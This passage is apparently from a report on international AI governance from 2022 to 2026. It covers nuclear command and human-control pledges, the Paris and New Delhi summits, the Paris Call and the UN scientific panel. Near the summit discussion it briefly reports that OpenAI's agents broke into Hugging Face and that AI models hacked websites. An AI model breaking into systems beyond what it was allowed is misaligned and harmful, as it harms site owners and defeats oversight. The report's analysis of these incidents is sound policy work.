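The usual proposal is to share methods and withhold dangerous content. Canada's institute argues for this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the country's industry department. It recommends that testers be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets and successful jailbreaks. The 2025 hacking exercise shows that this can work. The institutes used public tasks and downloadable models to learn which settings distort scores, and each can apply these findings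 to its own secret tests.

That reply is convincing for the network's work so far. Anyone who has tried to get round a refusal already knows the advice on prompts. A badly run test can mislead a government whether alignment proves easy or hard. Keeping China out protects little, since the members publish their guidance for everyone, and any exchange of testing practice between Washington and Beijing now has to happen through their own dialogue. The reply is less convincing as the network moves towards agents and dangerous abilities, where the method and the content are harder to separate. Members may then have to choose between guidance too general to be much use and details they would rather not publish.

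## Human control of nuclear launch decisions, 2022–2026

The testing institutes can compare methods on models that anyone can download, but nobody outside a government can test the software through which a nuclear-armed state commands its weapons. The main measure in this field is therefore a promise by governments to keep humans in control of launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France made that promise in 2022. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower version, the first joint promise of this kind by the United States and China. It required very little of them, and two years later it is still a single sentence with no procedure for carrying it out.

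### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the people and software that interpret what they detect, the communication links to the national leader, and the chain that carries orders to the forces. States could use AI in the warning systems, in advising the leader, or in the launch decision itself.

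Early warning is the most natural use for AI in nuclear command, because telling a missile launch from something harmless is a pattern-recognition problem. The danger is a false alarm like the one on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report wrong, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

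Some invented numbers show why better software would not remove the need for someone like Petrov. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 9%, so roughly ten alarms in eleven would still be false. But false alarms would come about once in 270 years instead of once in 27, so hardly any officer would have seen one. An officer who has never known the system to be wrong is less likely to doubt it when an alarm comes.

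AI could also advise the leader by summarising intelligence, estimating what the enemy intends or ranking responses. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and assembling advisers use up much of that time. A president with a few minutes left would still decide, but perhaps from a short list that a program had drawn up. This is fairly close to happening. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

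In the most automated arrangement, a machine would give the launch order. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. By most accounts its Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand, could pass on launch orders if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, although a few officers in a bunker probably still had to approve. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that new missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system that used AI. The best argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate has less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning. But a fault in the system could start the war it was meant to deter, with nobody able to stop it.

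Human control of the launch decision is among the clearest candidates for a low-regret measure because it is useful whether or not advanced AI proves hard to align. Even a well-aligned system can receive bad data. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch.

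### The allied statements of 2022

Britain made the first commitment in June 2022. In a policy paper on military AI, its defence ministry promised to keep the country's nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In July the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states may have nuclear weapons and the other members promise not to acquire them. The three states said they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, contained much the same commitment.

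The word "informing" extends the allied formula well beyond the launch order, because warnings of incoming missiles and lists of options also inform the decision to fire. But each government still judges which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean as little as a person watching a screen. The allies also described the formula as existing policy, so they were not giving anything up.

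The paper remained a statement by three governments. The review conference ended without agreement in August 2022, after Russia objected to the final text. In February 2023 the United States included the same commitment to human control of nuclear launch decisions in a broader declaration on military AI that it hoped other countries would join, but it dropped the nuclear clause from the revised version it published that November.

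### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Some press reports had suggested they would agree to keep AI out of nuclear command. They agreed only that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials who worked on technology led the American side. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing regarded the meeting at least partly as ordinary bilateral business. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but their accounts of it had little in common. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, chiefly the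 export controls on advanced chips. The two governments did not announce a second round.

In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control consultations with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse a document on military AI at a summit in Seoul.

The Lima agreement two months later was therefore a surprise. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan would not speak for China and said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The reporter assumed that the two sides had negotiated the sentence in advance, and Sullivan didn't dispute it.

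The sentence was probably easier to agree on because it involved so little of the Geneva agenda. Neither government had to discuss chips, reveal how a system worked or send technical staff to another meeting. It was also Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, so both leaders had some reason to want a result.

### What the two leaders affirmed

In the American account of the 2024 meeting, the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. China's account made the same point about nuclear weapons, with no substantive difference in wording. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, later quoted the central words as an affirmation by both governments.

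Some press accounts overstated the agreement, reporting that humans would control nuclear weapons, or nuclear command as a whole. The leaders' statement covers only the launch decision itself and does not mention the warning that prompts the decision or the advice that shapes it. It is narrower than the wording the United States had adopted with its allies two years earlier.

Sullivan said that nuclear risk reduction had to "start somewhere" and that human control was a straightforward principle to build on. He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried about the longer-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

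That concession is also the basis for the main objection to the statement. If neither government meant to let a machine make launch decisions, the statement prevented nothing, and each could sign it without changing any orders or equipment. A government that had such plans could also have signed, because nobody would have found out.

The statement could still help in two ways. Intentions can change, and the pressure to automate would come from fear of the other side's speed. Each government has less reason to remove people from its own launch decisions if it believes the other will keep them. The statement also gives officials in both countries something to cite when a contractor or a general proposes more automation. Both benefits depend on people in the two governments taking the statement seriously, and there is little public evidence that they do or don't. Sullivan had "gotten no assurances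 of any kind" that the incoming Trump administration would carry the work forward.

In December 2024 the US Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence law that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This gives the American position a firmer basis than a summit readout, though it again concerns the last stage of the launch process.

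### What the statement leaves out

Neither leader defined "human control". A president who reads the evidence, questions advisers and then decides is in control under any definition. It is less clear whether a president is in control if he has four minutes, sees a single recommendation from a program that has never been wrong, and approves it. Both cases satisfy the Lima sentence. A leader who authorises a system in peacetime to respond later under set conditions might also satisfy it, since a person would have made a decision at some point.

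The omission of warning and advice matters more, because militaries have good reasons to adopt AI for both. A state could keep the Lima promise and still let a model's mistake reach its leader as fact. A ban on AI in warning systems would also have drawbacks, since better detection can prevent errors as well as cause them. A more useful text might require people to check alarms against a source that doesn't rely on the same software, and set a minimum standard for testing. Following either rule would reveal little about how any particular system works.

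The third gap is verification. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot see whether a person or a program filters radar data. States are unlikely to open their command software to rivals, because a rival who understood it well enough to check it might also learn how to disrupt it. Governments could still publish doctrine, describe in general terms where a person must act, or brief one another on how they test for failure. The Lima statement requires none of this, and it names no official or body to discuss next steps.

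Of the four stages, the statement has reached agreement and gone no further. Both governments may be following it fully, but outsiders could probably learn of a breach only through a leak or an accident. The more important question is whether it has led to more demanding measures, which both governments had several chances to adopt over the next two years.

### The General Assembly's wider demand

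The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, its first on AI in nuclear command. It took note of the Lima statement and urged other countries to make similar declarations. Then it went much further than Biden and Xi had:

- It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI.
- It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.
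- It asked those states to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they put this into practice.
- It called for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures.

The resolution also covers dangers not mentioned at Lima. The Assembly warned that AI could distort the information used to make a decision and shorten the time for making it. It also warned that hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), intrusion or excessive trust in machines could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons. The third item in the list comes closer to a check than anything else in the texts of this period.

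The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons, namely France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

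Neither party to Lima voted for the text, which seems odd because the Assembly had quoted Lima with approval. France and Britain voted against it, even though the Assembly had also quoted their commitment to human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

The wording suggests some likely reasons. "Demands" is strong language for a body whose resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Control over whole command systems, rather than critical actions within them, is also hard to define. A government could reasonably ask whether a program that removes noise from a radar signal would count as a breach.

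The United States also had a broader objection to UN involvement. On the same day, the Assembly passed a more general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States opposed it, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation as saying that the general resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". He finds the American vote on the nuclear one consistent with the same outlook.

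*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The same divide appears in what governments have written on the subject. The narrow statement is backed by two nuclear-armed states, and the wider demand has the support of 118 governments but not of the states that own the systems it covers.

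### The treaty conferences of 2026

The NPT's nuclear and non-nuclear members had another opportunity to agree on AI in nuclear command at their 2026 review conference, which decides by consensus. The conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail, so the treaty's members have no agreed position on the issue.

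India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, stated its position at the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for the delegation, said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The Assembly had asked for this kind of declaration, and India's commitment, too, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

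The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, made a firmer call on 4 December 2026, when they ended a conference at the UN by asking all nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) also reports that no nuclear power attended.

### Declarations on other military AI

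States have been more willing to sign texts about military AI in general, though the two leading powers, the United States and China, have become less so. Both endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states, but not China, endorsed the American declaration of that year, a list of good practices for military AI. About 60 countries, again not including China, supported the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of some 85 countries present signed the summit's text, and neither the United States nor China did. In December 2025, 164 states backed a General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. All of these texts are non-binding.

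### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced what sounded like a large extension of Lima. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, carrying Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". By SI, or "super intelligence", he meant AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

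These are three different promises. The first covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. A nuclear launch would count under any sensible definition, so the understanding would cover what Biden and Xi discussed in Lima and much more. But it is weaker in another way, because Biden and Xi spoke of human control and Bessent spoke of involvement. Taken literally, his first version leaves the decision to the software, with a person playing some part in it.

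China's account is less detailed. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper drawing on the official news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report attributes the remark to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Trump told NBC only that he and Xi agreed that having guardrails was good.

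The two accounts are compatible, since Xi's phrase is broad enough to include military AI and Chinese readouts often reduce a conversation to a general principle. But in Lima in 2024, both governments endorsed the same specific words. This time, an American minister described an agreement in a television interview, and the Chinese report did not include it. Until both governments publish matching language, it is safer to treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American claim about a conversation than as an agreement like the one in Lima.

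Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi on the same day for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four short points. The last repeats that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration has no clause on AI, although two of the three leaders had discussed the subject that day.

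| Text | Whose words | What humans should control | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied paper, July 2022 | France, UK, US | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Covered where "critical" |
| Lima, November 2024 | China, US | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not covered |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, no nuclear-weapon state among them | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Covered |
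| Shenzhen, American account, November 2026 | Bessent | Humans "involved" in "any military decisions", or in major ones | Unclear |
| Shenzhen, Chinese account, November 2026 | Xi | AI in general | Not mentioned |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | China, Russia, US | No mention of AI | Not mentioned |

Russia is missing from every row of the table that concerns human control. This is a serious gap, since Russia has the largest nuclear arsenal and inherited Perimeter. The three-power declaration would have been the easiest place to fill it, because China and the United States had already agreed on a sentence that Russia could have endorsed without giving up much.

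The promised dialogue on nuclear risks and the separate AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold in September could still take up the subject. The Korea Times reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, expected working-level coordination among the three countries to continue. But the leaders set no date for the nuclear talks, and Putin told reporters that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

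## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–2026

The two latest meetings in the AI summit series that began at Bletchley, held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, added very little on safety. Their final texts deal mainly with access to AI, investment and development. These texts drew far more signatures than those from Bletchley and Seoul, and people who follow the series disagree about whether the wider support justified doing so little on safety.

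### What Paris inherited and what it agreed

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the summit, which was also the target date for proposals on shared risk thresholds. The first full International AI Safety Report had just come out.

The hosts wanted a broader event, so they called it the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust (which included safety), and global governance.

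The Paris summit's non-binding statement is about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentration in the AI market and limiting AI's environmental damage. In the one paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention risk thresholds, testing before release or loss of control. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the text as building on the two earlier summits. This is a fair description of the acknowledgements, but the planned actions have little to do with either summit.

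Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the European Union and the African Union. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64, including China and the Vatican. China had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom had joined it but refused to sign in Paris.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

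The British government said it agreed with much of the text but objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits these objections. Still, governments usually risk little by signing a vague text, so a wish to stay close to the new administration in Washington may also have influenced Britain's decision not to sign. Downing Street denied that it was following the American lead.

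The US government gave no detailed explanation. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance argued that AI could raise productivity across the economy, and that because nobody knows yet which uses will matter most, strict early rules could stop benefits that regulators would never learn about. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small firms, because large companies can spread legal fees over many more customers. Vance therefore advised governments to be suspicious when established companies ask for safety rules, which may mainly protect them from competitors. He complained about the burden of existing European rules on data and online content, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments,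 which he said used AI for surveillance and censorship. If he is right about those governments, a joint text with China constrains Beijing very little. Vance did not dismiss every safety concern, but he thought governments should put opportunity first.

This is a good argument against licences and halts, at least if alignment proves easy, but a weaker one against what Bletchley and Seoul produced. A start-up pays nothing when government institutes compare their test methods or scientists review the evidence, and the Paris statement regulated nobody. Vance's supporters could reply that voluntary texts can lead to binding ones, as the companies' own frameworks did in Europe and California. But the Trump administration found some safety work worth keeping, since it continued to test models before release.

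### What Paris set up

Most of the organisations that began in Paris work on access to AI. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reports that founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to connect public and private efforts and reduce digital divides. The platform, named Current AI, started with about $400 million from governments, foundations and companies, and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It had a chief executive by the end of 2025, so it has reached at least the second stage of adoption, "set up".

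France and two UN agencies also started a Coalition for Sustainable AI, with about 90 members. The International Energy Agency launched an online observatory on AI's energy use in April 2025. The signatories also planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs, but its output is harder to find. The one new body with "safety" in its name, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), builds free software that helps websites detect material such as child abuse images. This work is valuable but has little to do with the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley.

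The largest sums were for investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private spending on AI in France, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI across the EU. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The New Delhi Declaration was released late on 21 February, a day later than most people had expected. Both the United States and China endorsed it.

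Press reports give different numbers of signatories because countries kept joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The total of 91 therefore consists of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all signed. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only Nigeria and Türkiye did not sign.

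Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text. It has seven pillars, or "chakras":

- human capital
- broader access for social empowerment
- trustworthy AI
- energy efficiency
- AI in science
- sharing AI resources more widely
- economic growth and social good

Under most of them the signatories "take note of" some initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear. In the closest passage, the signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The passage also mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

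Vance would have had few objections to this. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, a position consistent with endorsing the declaration.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Indian developers made separate promises, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). They promised to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for its effects on jobs, and to improve tests of their models in more languages and settings. The second promise bears on safety, because the institutes' network had found that safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English. But neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities, and the declaration does not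 mention the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

Speakers did discuss severe risks at other sessions. At one on science and governance, Yoshua Bengio compared the problem to climate tipping points, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). He argued that nobody can prove in advance that a particular tipping point will occur, but a possible catastrophe still deserves policymakers' attention. Singapore promised to host a second scientific exchange on AI safety that May.

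### Did the series lose its purpose?

Critics object that the summits' hosts widened the agenda from safety to investment, access and development. Defenders answer that the wider agenda kept more countries involved, and that the safety work had moved to permanent bodies in any case. Comparing each summit's commitments is a reasonable way to test both claims.

| Summit | New undertakings on safety | Other new undertakings | Safety items by December 2026 |
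|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Scientific report, research network, government testing | Few | Report and testing in use; the network followed from Seoul |
| Seoul, 2024 | Company frameworks, shared risk thresholds, network of institutes | Cooperation on innovation and inclusion | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks; no thresholds; network in use |
| Paris, 2025 | Continued work on information integrity | Public-interest AI platform, observatories on energy and jobs | No separate body |
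| New Delhi, 2026 | Trusted AI Commons, multilingual tests by companies | Voluntary initiatives on access, science, skills and energy; data on AI use | Announced; use unclear |

The critics are right about the content, since every safety measure from the summit series that governments now use began at one of the first two.

The defenders are partly right that these measures were being handled outside the summits. The scientific report has its own secretariat and the institutes' network has its own meetings, so neither needed a paragraph in a summit declaration. But no permanent body was responsible for shared thresholds, and nobody took them over when France turned to other subjects.

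The claim about attendance is harder to assess. The number of countries endorsing the main government text went from 28 at Bletchley to 27 in Seoul, about 60 in Paris and 89 in New Delhi. But a broad agenda did not guarantee the support of the countries that matter most for frontier AI. China did not sign the fairly narrow text in Seoul, and the United States refused to sign a broad one in Paris. Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where the texts committed them to little. Four summits are too few for a firm conclusion, especially since the US government changed between the second and the third. The New Delhi declaration does not mention safety, so its 89 endorsements are poor evidence that those countries are still cooperating on it.

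Keeping everyone involved might still have been worthwhile if the summits had been useful in an emergency. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the next summit was 11 months away, and governments that wanted to respond together arranged other meetings.

### The November meetings outside the series

Macron held the first of these meetings on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, along with the US treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting ended with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), in which the signatories "reaffirm" a common responsibility for building safe AI.

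The Call is much closer to the Bletchley and Seoul texts than anything from the two summits since. Governments, developers and researchers committed to creating a common framework for evaluating models that draws on the network's work and covers weapons, hacking and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public archive. They promised better warnings of serious incidents. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to have ways of shutting them down, and governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

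OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Macron seems to have seen the problem, because two weeks later he argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain market access. He also said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed (RTTNews 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The market access condition would turn an undemanding pledge into a trade rule, and he would need many more governments behind him to enforce it.

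The United Nations and Barbados co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the idea arose from concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The hosts did not plan to negotiate rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed the meeting by asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the final text is an appeal by the hosts, not an agreement, and that there was no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing.

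### Geneva 2027 and the missing secretariat

Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced the venue in New Delhi and said that the Geneva summit would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The plan had softened by August. Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities as AI as a source of prosperity for all and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations, and the main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

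Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is preparing the summit, wants as little regulation as possible. cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reports that the government's main aim is to show AI companies that Switzerland is an attractive place to work. The government would also rather have ministers responsible for AI attend than heads of government, hoping for more concrete discussions.

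Switzerland intends to address the lack of continuity. It wants "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", in the words of NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and a joint declaration that the Emirates would develop further a year later, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). This would be the first time a host had agreed in advance to continue the previous host's text.

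A group of researchers convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative compared several forms of secretariat for the summit series and argued that the series should keep its focus on advanced AI. At present each host starts almost from scratch, and nobody has the job of reporting whether earlier promises were kept. A small staff could publish a list before each summit showing who had promised what and whether they had done it, much as METR already does for the companies' frameworks. The list would cost little compared with the summit itself, and it would move several measures towards the fourth stage, "checked".

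Governments that expect a public score may promise less, though the New Delhi declaration suggests they already promise little. A secretariat might also duplicate the UN's work on AI unless it limited itself to the summits' own promises.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to secure global guardrails against loss of control of AI, and that it needs the support of the United States and China to do so. Both countries are members of the G20, which meets every year but, like the AI summits, has no permanent secretariat.

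## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2024–2026

The host of each AI summit chooses the guests and subjects. The United Nations has permanent staff and 193 member states, so it is well suited to work that should continue from year to year and include every country. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue first met five days later. Both have reached the third stage of adoption (in use), but the Dialogue has not yet decided anything, and the United States voted against the panel's membership.

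### From two resolutions to a panel

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, a US draft on using safe and trustworthy AI for development. On 1 July it adopted a second, a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build the skills and infrastructure they need for AI. Neither resolution was binding or created a new body, but both passed without a vote, and the United States and China did not block each other's texts.

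UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a High-level Advisory Body of 39 experts for proposals. *Governing AI for Humanity*, their final report of September 2024, suggested a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a global fund, among other steps. The body considered an international AI agency but did not yet recommend one.

Later that month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that committed them to setting up a panel and a dialogue. Negotiators in New York then took several months to settle the details, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

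### How the two bodies work

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general holds an open call for candidates, and governments may send nominations. He recommends 40 people for the scientific panel, who must be balanced by region and sex, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep disclosing them. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

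Their task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year, may add briefs on particular topics, and update member states up to twice a year. They may not prescribe policies. The resolution gives them no power to test models or demand information from companies, so they depend on what others publish. They also may not cover military AI, including its use in nuclear command, which was the subject of a separate resolution that December.

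The Assembly gave neither the panel nor the Dialogue a new budget. UN staff support both within existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may donate if they do so publicly. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, supported the panel's first report.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups take part. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Dialogue has no procedure for adopting rules. The closest it comes is requiring the co-chairs of the second meeting to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

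### The 40 members and the vote

*UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries came forward for the panel. The 40 people on Guterres's list came from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the maximum, while Russia, Iran, Israel and Saint Kitts and Nevis are among those with one.

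In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most of America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. Six months earlier, no government had called for a vote on the resolution that created the panel.

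The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, has long written about online disinformation.

### What the panel found

The members first met in March 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said they had written the report in about a month and a half. It covers seven domains:

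- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported very fast technical progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This progress is concentrated in a few countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

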